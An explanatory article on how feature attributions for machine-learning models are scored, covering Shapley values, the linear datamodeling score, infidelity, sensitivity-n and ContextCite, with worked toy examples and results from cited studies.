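# Metrics borrowed from other fields to evaluate feature attributions

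## What feature attributions are and which fields their scores come from

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, that represent how much each feature contributed to one prediction by a machine-learning model. The features can be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a film review or the fields of a loan application. Developers use attributions to check whether a model relies on something it shouldn't. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed using them to pick the reasons that US lenders must legally give applicants they reject. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines this use in detail.

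Dozens of methods compute feature attributions, and their results differ a lot. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues compared six of them on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Researchers therefore need to score the methods, but there is usually no known correct attribution to compare them with. They have borrowed measures from training-data attribution, regression, object detection, information retrieval, eye-tracking, image comparison, economics and psychological testing.

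The online textbook chapter *Shapley Values* gives an invented example. A model predicts a price of €300,000 for a 50 m² apartment on the second floor, near a park, in a building that bans cats. The model's average prediction over all apartments is €310,000. An attribution divides the €10,000 shortfall among the apartment's features: the park adds €30,000, the floor area adds €10,000, the second floor adds nothing, and the cat ban subtracts €50,000.

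### Removing features and adding up attributions

The €50,000 is a loss relative to the average apartment. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as explaining the prediction at one input relative to a second input, which stands for the absence of the features. This second input, the reference input, may be a black or grey image, a blurred copy of the photograph or an average record. In the apartment example, the reference is a whole dataset, from which we draw replacement values at random.

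Ablation means removing a chosen set of features from an input, or replacing them with reference values, and running the model again. Most models cannot accept an input with missing features, so in practice researchers replace them. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) tries three replacements for pixels. Replacing a pixel with the dataset's mean colour hardly changes it if it was already near the mean. Random values destroy the information more thoroughly, but they produce images unlike anything in the training data, and the model may respond to them arbitrarily. Blurring keeps the image closer to ordinary pictures but may leave the information in place.

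The choice of reference input changes the attribution. Sarpong and Commey take a model that multiplies two inputs, f = x₁x₂, at the point (1, 1). They apply integrated gradients, which accumulates the slope of the output along a straight line from the reference to the input. With (0, 0) as the reference, the method credits each input with ½. With (1, 0) as the reference, it gives 0 to the first input and 1 to the second, because only the second differs from the reference. Both results are correct, since each attributes the change in output from a different reference. The choice also affects the scoring. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows for a linear toy model that, with zero as the reference, two common removal tests score the pixel ranking produced by multiplying each pixel by its gradient above any other ranking.

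Attributions turn into predictions once somebody adds them up. Write S for the set of features that stay in the input. The additive form is

g(S) = base value + sum of the attributions of the features in S,

where the base value is the output at the reference input. Sarpong and Commey credit the general statement to Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper on SHAP, a widely used attribution method, and they treat the form as the common language of SHAP, integrated gradients and several other methods, which differ in how they arrive at the numbers. An additive attribution is one that its makers offer for summing in this way.

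For the apartment, g(park, area) = 310,000 + 30,000 + 10,000 = €350,000. *Shapley Values* includes one such ablation. It keeps the park and the area but takes the floor and the cat rule from another apartment drawn at random, and the model's output is then €320,000. The figures are made up and a single random draw proves little, but several of the borrowed metrics measure this gap between a sum of attributions and an actual output.

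Attributions satisfy completeness if they sum to the prediction minus the prediction at the reference input. The apartment's four attributions do, since they sum to −€10,000. Integrated gradients also satisfies completeness, but plain gradients do not. The method in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which attributes a language model's outputs to its internal representations and weights, is an extreme case of lacking completeness. It only compares scores with one another, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing it computes, and the total is arbitrary.

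Completeness is a weak guarantee because it fixes only the sum of all the scores, not the sum for any smaller group of features. An attribution that assigned the entire −€10,000 to the second floor would be complete.

### Three features and one interaction

A model small enough to write out in full will serve for checking metrics by hand. It has three features and eight possible outputs, one for each set of features present:

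| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 3.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 |
| all three | 4.5 |

Features 1 and 3 together give 4, the sum of their separate effects (3 + 1), and features 2 and 3 give 3 (2 + 1). Features 1 and 2 would give 5 if their effects also added, but they give only 3.5. The difference of −1.5 is an interaction, the part of several features' joint effect that is not the sum of their separate effects. A negative interaction typically indicates redundancy, as when two words in a review express the same praise and the second adds little.

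One can always separate interactions out like this. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, work with groups of training data where this example has features, but the algebra is the same. Let zᵢ be 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. Any table of outputs then has exactly one expansion into a constant, a term for each feature, a term for each pair, and so on up to a term for all of them together. Here it is

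output = 3z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ − 1.5z₁z₂.

The three-way term is zero because the other terms, 3 + 2 + 1 − 1.5, already sum to 4.5. The additive form includes only the first three of these, so any additive attribution has to add the −1.5 to terms where it does not quite belong.

Two obvious ways of scoring the features give the wrong total. Adding each feature alone to the reference input gives 3, 2 and 1, which sum to 6. Removing each feature alone from the full input gives 1.5, 0.5 and 1, which sum to 3. The two methods also rank the features differently, with feature 2 second when features are added and last when they are removed.

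The Shapley value is a feature's marginal contribution averaged over all orders in which features can be added. It comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players. Three features have six orders:

| Order of arrival | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Feature 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
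| 2, 1, 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | **2.25** | **1.25** | **1** |

The averages sum to 4.5, so the attribution is complete. With d features the number of orders grows too fast to list, and the usual formula groups them by the set S that arrives before feature i:

φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ],

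where v is the model's output. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. For feature 1 the sum is ⅓·3 + ⅙·1.5 + ⅙·3 + ⅓·1.5 = 2.25 again.

Shapley's rule splits the −1.5 equally between features 1 and 2, giving −0.75 to each. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that is complete, treats interchangeable features alike, gives nothing to a feature that never changes the output, and is linear. Because the rule is linear, one can attribute each term of the expansion separately and add up the results. In the term −1.5z₁z₂ alone, features 1 and 2 are interchangeable and feature 3 does nothing, so the split must be even.

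A feature's Shapley value can differ from the drop in output when that feature is removed, though the two are easy to confuse. Feature 1 has a Shapley value of 2.25, but removing it from the full input lowers the output by 1.5.

### Why nobody can look up the correct attribution

Knowing all eight outputs of the small model doesn't settle how much each feature contributed. Assigning the whole interaction to feature 1 gives attributions of 1.5, 2 and 1, while assigning it to feature 2 gives 3, 0.5 and 1. Both lists are complete, as are the Shapley values, and no further run of the model could decide between the three. Choosing by symmetry reflects a preference about fairness, not a fact about the model. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice is somewhat subjective for a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. At inputs 1 and 3, with zeros as the reference, their method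 gives all the credit to the first input, and the Shapley approach gives half to each.

Computing exact Shapley values for d features generally means ablating 2ᵈ sets of features. Sarpong and Commey put the general limit at around 20 features, though special algorithms can handle more for decision trees. Even a small photograph has thousands of pixels. Tests of attributions are also hard to interpret, because the attribution method may not be the cause of a bad result. Sundararajan and colleagues found that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish between three possible causes: unnatural inputs produced by the ablation, a misbehaving model, and a misbehaving attribution method. They therefore argued from axioms instead of testing.

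There are exceptions. If a model has no interactions between features, the correct attribution for each feature is its separate effect relative to a fixed reference input. Researchers can also plant a feature that the model must rely on and check whether the attribution gives it a high score.

Evaluating an attribution usually requires deciding what it should agree with. Faithfulness is agreement with what the model actually depends on, and plausibility is agreement with what people consider relevant. An attribution can easily have one without the other. For example, if a classifier recognises a butterfly partly by the leaf it sits on, an attribution that highlights only the butterfly will match a box that a person drew around it but will be wrong about the model. An attribution that also highlights the leaf will score lower against the box, even though it is right about the model.

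People can state what they find relevant, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions. Shanklin and colleagues trace much of the resulting disagreement to the attribution itself, which can be read as a prediction of how the output changes, as a ranking, or as a selection of top features. The small model's Shapley values accurately predict the effect of removing feature 3 (a drop of 1) but are off by 0.75 for removing feature 1. As a ranking, they put feature 2 above feature 3, which agrees with how much each feature adds alone but not with how much the output drops when each is removed. A metric has to use one of these readings, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three well-known faithfulness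 metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

### Pearson, Spearman and R-squared

Metrics that treat attributions as predictions compare the predicted outputs, or changes in output, with the actual ones. Three measures of agreement are in common use, and they differ in which errors they ignore.

Spearman correlation replaces every number by its rank and compares the ranks. It ignores everything except order. Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of numbers follow a rising straight line, whatever its slope and starting height, so it ignores scale and offset. R-squared is 1 minus the squared error of the predictions divided by the squared error from always guessing the mean of the actual values. It ignores neither scale nor offset, and it turns negative when the predictions do worse than the mean. Suppose the actual changes in four ablations are 1, 2, 3 and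 4:

| Predicted changes | Fault | Spearman | Pearson | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | each too high by 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | each twice too large | 1 | 1 | −5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 10 | last one far too large | 1 | 0.89 | −6.2 |

Whether the third row is a bad attribution depends on the user. It is just as useful for finding which features matter most, but somebody using it to explain a price in euros would be wrong by a factor of two. Published values of R-squared need checking, because some authors refit a straight line before computing it or report the square of the Pearson correlation, and either step makes the value ignore scale and offset again.

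The best-known test of summed features uses Pearson correlation. It removes many random sets of n features, adds up the attributions in each set, and correlates the sums with the drops in output. Gevaert and colleagues call it Sensitivity-n and use 100 random sets per image. Shanklin and colleagues list essentially the same computation as faithfulness correlation, and *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) calls it fidelity, so papers that report differently named scores may have measured the same thing. Because all the sets have the same size, adding a constant to every attribution changes every sum by the same amount, which does not change the correlation. The arbitrary totals of *Matryoshka attribution* would therefore do no harm in this test, though they would if the sets varied in size.

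Another metric, infidelity, averages the squared gap between predicted and actual change, so its plain form penalizes attributions with the wrong scale, as R-squared does. Gevaert and colleagues remove this penalty by first multiplying the attributions by the best-fitting factor.

### Where the metrics come from

The closest relative of feature attribution is training-data attribution, which credits a model's output to the examples it learned from. A third branch credits the output to components inside the model, such as single neurons or layers. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the three share their techniques (perturbation, gradients and linear approximation) and differ mainly in what they attribute to. Their examples line up well:

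| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Model components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or alter directly, and measure the change | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Causal tracing |
| Average marginal contributions over many sets | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use gradients at one point | Gradient × input | GradDot | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear model to many removals | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

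The bottom row matters most for scoring. LIME turns off random sets of features, records the outputs and fits a linear model, whose coefficients are the attributions. A datamodel is also a linear fit, but to the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training data. Both produce the additive form g(S), so a test of one can be used for the other. One such test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), is the rank correlation between summed attributions and actual model outputs over randomly chosen subsets. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines LDS with Spearman correlation and adds a Pearson version.

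Zhang and colleagues also record the opposing view, that the branches have different purposes and have done well by developing separately. The branches' metrics also need different amounts of compute. Checking LDS in data attribution, where it originated, takes hundreds of retraining runs in the open-source library *Bergson* (2026), whereas each check in feature attribution takes one more pass through a trained model. But the feature attribution results are harder to interpret, because greying out parts of a photograph produces an unusual image, whereas a smaller training set is still an ordinary one.

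The other metrics come from more distant fields. The table lists where each arose and what it measured there. The last column matters most for interpreting a score, because summing attributions presupposes that they are additive, while a metric that uses only their order, location or spread can score attributions that were not meant to be added. Removal-curve area is the exception, since researchers devised the removal procedure for feature attribution itself and borrowed only the practice of summarising a curve by its area.

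| Metric | Field of origin | What it scored there | What it scores here | What it uses of the attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear datamodeling score (LDS) | Training-data attribution | Predicted against actual outputs of models retrained on random subsets | Predicted against actual outputs with random sets of features present | Sums, then the order of the sums |
| Pearson correlation, R-squared | Statistics, regression | Fitted against observed values | Summed attributions against changes in output | Sums |
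| Removal-curve area | Feature attribution | – | How fast the output falls or rises as features leave or enter | Order |
| ROC area | Signal detection | How well a detector separates signals from noise | Whether relevant features get higher attributions than irrelevant ones | Order |
| Precision and recall | Information retrieval | Whether a search returns the relevant documents | Whether the top features are the ones people marked | Order |
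| Intersection over union | Object detection | Overlap of a predicted box with the true one | Overlap of the top pixels with a marked region | Location |
| Gaze-map scores | Eye-tracking | Predicted against recorded points of gaze | Attributions against where people looked | Location |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | Image comparison | A distorted picture against the original | One attribution map against another | Location |
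| Gini coefficient | Economics | Inequality of incomes | How far a few features hold most of the attribution | Spread |
| Reliability statistics | Psychological testing | Consistency of test scores | Consistency of a metric's verdicts across inputs or repetitions | Nothing directly; they take the metric's scores |

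## Adding up attributions to predict the effect of removing inputs

An additive attribution makes a prediction for every possible ablation, and anyone who can run the model can check those predictions. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) checks them for one input in four steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the features. The features in a subset stay in the input, and the others go.
2. For each subset, add up the attributions of the features that stay.
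3. Run the model on each ablated input and record its output.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the sums and the outputs.

Write aᵢ for the attribution of feature i, v(S) for the output when only the features in S are present, and S₁, …, Sₘ for the random subsets. Then

LDS = ρ( [Σ aᵢ over S₁, …, Σ aᵢ over Sₘ], [v(S₁), …, v(Sₘ)] ),

where ρ is the Spearman correlation. Researchers usually report the average over many inputs. An LDS of 1 means that the sums put all the ablations in the right order, from lowest output to highest. An LDS near 0 means that the sums are no help in ordering them.

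Only ranks count, so the base value and the units don't affect the result. Using a probability or its logarithm also gives the same result, because both put the ablations in the same order.

### From retrained models to shortened prompts

LDS grew out of datamodels, which are linear models fitted to the outputs of retrained models. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) tried to predict a trained model's output from only the list of examples in its training set. They trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. For each test photograph, they recorded how far the correct class's score exceeded the highest wrong one, then fitted a linear model to predict this margin, with one coefficient per training photograph. They used LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. On new random halves,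 the predicted and expected outputs had a Pearson correlation above 0.99, which is surprisingly linear for a process as complicated as training a neural network.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned this check into a score for any data attribution method and named it. They found problems with each alternative. Looking at the top-ranked training examples is subjective, and comparing with exact leave-one-out effects or Shapley values takes too much computation for large models. Success at a side task, such as finding mislabelled examples, depends too much on the task. They also noted that the vast majority of data attribution methods are additive, some by axiom and others because they use a first-order approximation, so summing seemed a fair way to turn any of them into a predictor.

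They trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the training set. They averaged the five outputs for each half because models trained on the same data differ by chance. They then averaged the LDS over 2,000 test examples. Their method, TRAK, approximates the network with a model that is linear in the network's parameters. It scored about as well as datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation, while the older influence functions scored far lower on neural networks.

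Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, applied the score to the inputs of language models, which can be removed without retraining the model. In context attribution, a model reads some documents and answers a question, and the attribution gives each sentence in the documents a number for its share in the answer. They remove a sentence by deleting it from the prompt. The output is the probability that the model assigns to its original answer, so the model does not write a new answer for each ablation.

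ContextCite is also the name of the paper's attribution method, which works much like a datamodel. It keeps each sentence with probability ½, records the probability of the original answer, and repeats this a few dozen times. It converts these probabilities to log-odds, because a straight line is awkward to fit to numbers confined between 0 and 1. It then runs LASSO on the log-odds and uses the coefficients as the attributions.

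In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 ablations were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two of the sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The method needs fewer ablations than there are sentences because an answer typically depends on only a few of them. The number of ablations needed grows linearly with the number of relevant sentences, but only logarithmically with the total number of sentences.

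### How ContextCite scored

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested two small models, Llama-3-8B from Meta and Phi-3-mini from Microsoft, on up to 1,000 random examples from each of three datasets. TyDi QA asks questions about a whole Wikipedia article, 166 sentences long on average. Hotpot QA asks questions that require combining several documents (42 sentences), and CNN DailyMail supplies news articles to summarise (32 sentences). The researchers split each response into sentences, scored the attributions for each one separately, and averaged. ContextCite got 32, 64, 128 or 256 ablations. It competed with four simpler ways of scoring a sentence of the context:

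- Leave-one-out: how far the log-probability of the response falls when that sentence alone is missing.
- Attention: the average weight that the model's attention layers put on the sentence while producing the response.
- Gradient norm: the size of the gradient of the response's log-probability with respect to the sentence's words.
- Semantic similarity: how close the sentence is to the response according to a separate embedding model.

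Besides LDS they used a second metric, the top-k log-probability drop. It deletes the k sentences with the highest attributions, all at once, and measures the fall:

top-k drop = log p(response | full context) − log p(response | context without the top k).

They computed it for k = 1, 3 and 5. It corresponds to a single point on a removal curve, and it uses only the order of the attributions.

With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat every baseline on both metrics, and more ablations improved it further. Attention did nearly as well for Llama-3-8B but badly for Phi-3-mini. Leave-one-out did no better on TyDi QA, even though it needs one run per sentence, about five times as many runs as ContextCite's smallest setting. ContextCite also did best on Mistral-7B and, in a smaller test, on Llama-3-70B.

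The baseline attention weights and gradient norms were not designed to be added up. They can't be negative, so they can't represent a sentence that makes the response less likely. A low LDS for these baselines shows only that their sums predict badly. Their rankings may still be useful, and the top-k drop tests that better.

ContextCite's LDS was lower when Cohen-Wang and colleagues used single words as features instead of sentences. They suggest that an answer may depend on many words, or that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do. Deleting a whole sentence can also change the meaning of another. If one sentence introduces John, the next introduces Charlie and a third reports what "he" did, deleting the second makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie.

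Two years later Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, computed LDS for ContextCite and three newer methods on the same three datasets. They used Llama-3-8B and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B first and for the larger Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, second:

| Method | How it gets its numbers | TyDi QA | Hotpot QA | CNN DailyMail |
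|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Linear fit to random ablations | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.85 |
| AttriBoT | Fast approximation of leave-one-out | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.85 / 0.84 |
| TracLLM | Guided search with scores like leave-one-out | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.82 / 0.71 |
| TokenShapley | Shapley-style values from the model's hidden states | 0.39 / 0.46 | 0.12 / 0.11 | 0.26 / 0.33 |

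Values around 0.9 are high for any attribution metric, so these models are nearly additive at the level of sentences, at least with respect to the order of the ablations. TokenShapley ranks last, despite being named after Shapley values. It takes its scores from hidden states instead of from changes in the response's probability.

Trinh and colleagues were mainly interested in a failure that LDS doesn't detect. If a model already learned a fact in training, deleting the sentence that states it from the context hardly changes the answer. The sentence then gets an attribution near zero, and LDS stays high because that number correctly predicts the effect of the deletion. They fine-tuned models on some of the documents that later appeared in the context and compared each method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning. The agreement was only between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means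 identical rankings.

This doesn't always seem to be an attribution error. A score near zero correctly measures the effect of deleting the sentence, but a reader would be wrong to take it to mean that the document doesn't support the answer.

### Other scores that use the same sums

Several other metrics also treat the attributions as the coefficients of a linear predictor, the additive form g(S), and compare its predictions with real ablations. They differ in which ablations they use, how they measure disagreement, and where the base value comes from. Of the eight faithfulness criteria that Shanklin and colleagues write in a common form, only infidelity and faithfulness correlation use attributions this way. The other six require only a ranking or a selection of features.

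**R-squared of a surrogate.** LIME and ContextCite fit a linear model, called a surrogate, to the outputs for ablated inputs. R-squared measures how well the surrogate fits, using the surrogate's own constant and units. For LIME, it measures the fit near the original input, because LIME gives more weight to ablations that change the input little. ContextCite weights all its ablations equally, so a high R-squared under one weighting does not imply a high one under the other.

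**Infidelity.** Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed the expected squared gap between the predicted and the actual change:

infidelity = E[ ( I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ].

x is the input, f the model, I a random vector of amounts to subtract from the features, and φ the explanation. A lower score is better. Subtracting I can move a random set of features to their reference values, or move the whole input to a reference with some noise added. For photographs, Yeh and colleagues remove square patches, because most of what a single missing pixel contained can be inferred from its neighbours.

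In this formula, φ is a change per unit of the feature, so additive attributions can't always be entered directly. Suppose the floor area of the 50 m² apartment adds €10,000 to its price, relative to a reference apartment of 30 m². Then φ is €500 per square metre, which is multiplied by I = 20. Using the additive attribution of €10,000 as φ would predict a change of €200,000. If I only marks features as removed or kept, additive attributions can be used directly, and I·φ is the sum of the attributions of the removed features.

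**Faithfulness correlation.** Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, fix the number of features to remove and compute

corr over sets R of that size ( Σ aᵢ over R, f(x) − f(x with R at reference values) ).

There are usually far too many sets to try, so they sample, and they warn that the estimate may be inaccurate.

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) began with an exact property called **sensitivity-n**. An attribution satisfies it if, for every set of n features, their attributions sum to the change in output when that set is removed. When n is the total number of features, this is completeness. Removing one feature at a time, which they call occlusion, satisfies it for n = 1 by construction. They proved that none of the five methods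 they studied can satisfy it for every n unless the model behaves linearly.

They therefore measured how close each method comes by computing a Pearson correlation for each n from 1 up to about 80% of the features, averaged over a thousand inputs. Occlusion's correlation was highest at n = 1 and fell steadily as n grew, while integrated gradients did better on larger sets. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods gave the same high correlation at almost every n because each word contributed more or less independently of the others.

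| Score | Ablations | Measure of agreement | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDS | Random subsets, of one size or many | Spearman | Base value, units, any order-preserving distortion |
| Surrogate R-squared | Those used for the fit, or new ones | Squared error relative to guessing the mean | Nothing, but the surrogate supplies its own constant |
| Infidelity | Any distribution the user picks | Squared error | Nothing |
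| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of one size | Pearson | Base value, units |
| Sensitivity-n | Random sets, one size at a time | Pearson for each size | Base value, units |

### The small model over all eight subsets

The model with three features is small enough to try every ablation. Its Shapley values were 2.25, 1.25 and 1:

| Features present | Actual output | Sum of attributions | Error |
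|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 3.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| all three | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

The sums rank in the same order as the outputs, with one exception. The sum for features 1 and 2 is higher than the sum for features 1 and 3, but the output is lower. This swap lowers the Spearman correlation only slightly, to 0.976. The four errors of 0.75 give a mean squared error of 4 × 0.5625 / 8 = 0.281. The squared deviations of the outputs from their mean of 2.625 add up to 16.375, so R-squared is 1 − 2.25/16.375 = 0.863.

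Other attributions for the same model separate the metrics. The last two columns give sensitivity-n, the Pearson correlation when one feature or two features are removed:

| Attributions of features 1, 2, 3 | Spearman | Mean squared error | R-squared | Remove one | Remove two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values: 2.25, 1.25, 1 | 0.976 | 0.281 | 0.863 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Ten times those: 22.5, 12.5, 10 | 0.976 | 550 | −267 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
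| Each feature added alone: 3, 2, 1 | 0.976 | 0.563 | 0.725 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each feature removed alone: 1.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.976 | 1.688 | 0.176 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The same for all: 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.919 | 0.5 | 0.756 | undefined | undefined |

Multiplying the attributions by ten doesn't change the correlations, but it makes the mean squared error and R-squared much worse. More surprisingly, the first four rows have the same Spearman correlation, even though the fourth puts features 2 and 3 in the opposite order of importance from the others. There are only eight subsets here, and a larger model would separate the rows better.

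The last row is more worrying because equal attributions reach 0.919 without containing any information about which feature matters. Their sums count the features present, and in this model more features nearly always mean a higher output. Drawing subsets of a single size removes this effect, because equal attributions then produce equal sums and no correlation. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* points out that LDS is undefined in such a case even if the attributions are the exact Shapley values.

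The squared error also depends on whether one starts from the reference input or the full input. The table starts from the reference input, where the output is 0, and adds up attributions. Infidelity starts from the full input and predicts how much the output drops when inputs are removed, which makes the third and fourth rows swap their errors of 0.563 and 1.688. The Shapley values have an error of 0.281 either way because they are complete, meaning they sum to the difference between the outputs at the full and reference inputs.

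The sensitivity-n columns give a small example of what Ancona and colleagues found with occlusion. Attributions computed by removing each feature alone are perfect for one removal and mediocre for two. Attributions computed by adding each feature alone show the opposite pattern, and the Shapley values fall in between in both columns.

### Whether LDS favours linear fits

ContextCite fits a linear model to the effects of random ablations, and LDS measures how well a linear model predicts those effects. Park and colleagues acknowledge the same connection in data attribution, where they describe datamodels as an "oracle" for LDS. Trinh and colleagues object that such metrics tend to favour methods built on the same perturbations, so LDS suits ContextCite and the top-1 drop suits leave-one-out.

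The explanation with the lowest infidelity is the least-squares fit, without a constant term, of the changes in output to the perturbations. Yeh and colleagues show that familiar methods minimise infidelity for particular perturbations. Occlusion is optimal when the perturbations set one feature at a time to zero, the plain gradient when they change one feature by a vanishingly small amount, and Shapley values when they use random subsets of features with a certain weighting by size.

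Shanklin and colleagues find a similar match between a metric and the method that Wells Fargo's researchers proposed for choosing which reasons to give rejected applicants. Picking the factors with the largest Shapley values maximises a version of faithfulness correlation that uses that same weighting. A developer who knows how a method works can often define a metric on which it scores best, so a top score on that metric is weak evidence for the method.

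The attributions with the best score can also be wrong. If all eight subsets of the small model are equally likely, the attributions with the lowest infidelity are about 2.06, 1.06 and 0.81. They score 0.176, compared with 0.281 for the Shapley values. But feature 3, the only feature whose correct attribution is beyond dispute, interacts with neither of the others and adds exactly 1 to every subset, so its attribution should be 1, not 0.81. The fit lowers it to compensate for the interaction between the other two features. Allowing a free constant, as datamodels and ContextCite do, restores the attributions to 2.25, 1.25 and 1 and reduces the mean squared error to 0.141.

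Trinh and colleagues' figures suggest that this favouritism sometimes has little effect on LDS. On the larger Qwen3 model, AttriBoT, which is not a fit to random ablations, came within 0.02 of ContextCite's LDS on all three datasets. On Llama-3-8B the gap was about 0.1. But AttriBoT also lost to ContextCite there on the top-1 drop, where, by definition, no method can beat exact leave-one-out. AttriBoT's shortcuts, or the way the comparison implemented them, therefore probably explain part of its lower LDS too.

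The force of this objection depends on what the attributions are for. If the goal is to predict what happens when random parts of a prompt are removed, a method that fits such ablations does that, and its high LDS is deserved. The objection is stronger if the same LDS is used as evidence that the method has found the causes of an answer in some broader sense.

Scoring a surrogate on held-out ablations, which play no part in the fit, prevents overfitting from inflating its score. A surrogate with 98 coefficients can usually reproduce 32 outputs exactly, whatever they are, so its R-squared on those 32 ablations doesn't show how well it predicts new ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared LASSO with ordinary least squares on held-out ablations and found that LASSO needed far fewer runs to predict well. They also suggest that users hold out a few ablations for each answer and compute LDS on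 them before trusting the attributions. A fair final score also needs subsets that weren't used for tuning. TRAK, for example, sets attributions below a threshold to zero, and Park and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the highest LDS.

Testing on held-out ablations doesn't check the assumptions that the fit and the test share. Both delete text in the same way, record the probability of the same response, and draw ablations from the same distribution. With 98 sentences, an ablation that keeps each with probability ½ removes about 49 of them, and almost never just one. Neither the fit nor the test therefore covers the case where only one sentence is removed, which is what a user needs to know to tell how much that sentence contributed to the full context. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) instead targets these single deletions, and studies how few runs of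 the model are enough to approximate the effects of all of them.

The choice of distribution affects the results. Cohen-Wang and colleagues repeated their fit with the Shapley weighting, which emphasises ablations that remove almost nothing or almost everything. Removing the sentences that this fit ranked highest produced smaller top-k drops, especially when it used few ablations.

A stronger test uses ablations that differ from those used in the fit. Ilyas and colleagues fitted their datamodels to random halves of the training set, then used them to choose specific photographs to remove from the whole set. For half of the test photographs, removing fewer than 200 chosen photographs from the 50,000 in the training set made the retrained model misclassify the test photograph. The coefficients were fitted to removals of 25,000 photographs at a time, but they also predicted the effect of these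 much smaller removals. Users of input attributions can run a version of this test that takes less compute by calculating LDS separately for ablations that remove a tenth, half and nine tenths of the features.

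## When the additive prediction fails, and how much sampling error it carries

Heidari and colleagues give an example in which the Shapley values are exact but the LDS is undefined. It has four units, which are groups of training data in their paper but could also be sentences in a prompt. The output is 1 if a subset contains at least one of units 1 and 2 and at least one of units 3 and 4, and 0 otherwise. A question that needs two facts behaves like this when two sentences each state the first fact and two others each state the second.

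The four units are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of ¼, and the values in every subset of two units sum to ½. But the output is 1 for four of these six subsets and 0 for {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Because all six sums are equal, the LDS is undefined on these subsets.

Other attributions do no better on them, because the problem comes from adding attributions, whatever their values. The sums for a two-unit subset and for the two units it leaves out always add up to the same total, so if one ranks second from the bottom, the other ranks second from the top. The two failing subsets are such a pair. Their average rank is then 3.5, the same as the average over all six subsets, so the Spearman correlation is 0 for any four attributions, unless they make all the sums equal.

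Writing the output as an expansion, as for the three-feature model, makes the reason visible:

output = (z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂)(z₃ + z₄ − z₃z₄).

Multiplying this out gives nine terms, none of which involves only one unit, so the function consists entirely of interactions. Yet an additive function that adds ¼ for each unit present has the same four Shapley values, so nobody could use the attributions to tell the two functions apart.

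### One attribution, five scores

Over all 16 subsets the sums are no longer constant, because they grow with the number of units present. If tied subsets share their average rank, the Spearman correlation is 220 / √(312.5 × 252) = 0.784. Other choices of subsets give other results:

| Units present in the subsets drawn | LDS of the exact Shapley values |
|---|---|
| Two | undefined |
| Two or three | 0.41 |
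| One or two | 0.67 |
| Any number (all 16 subsets) | 0.78 |
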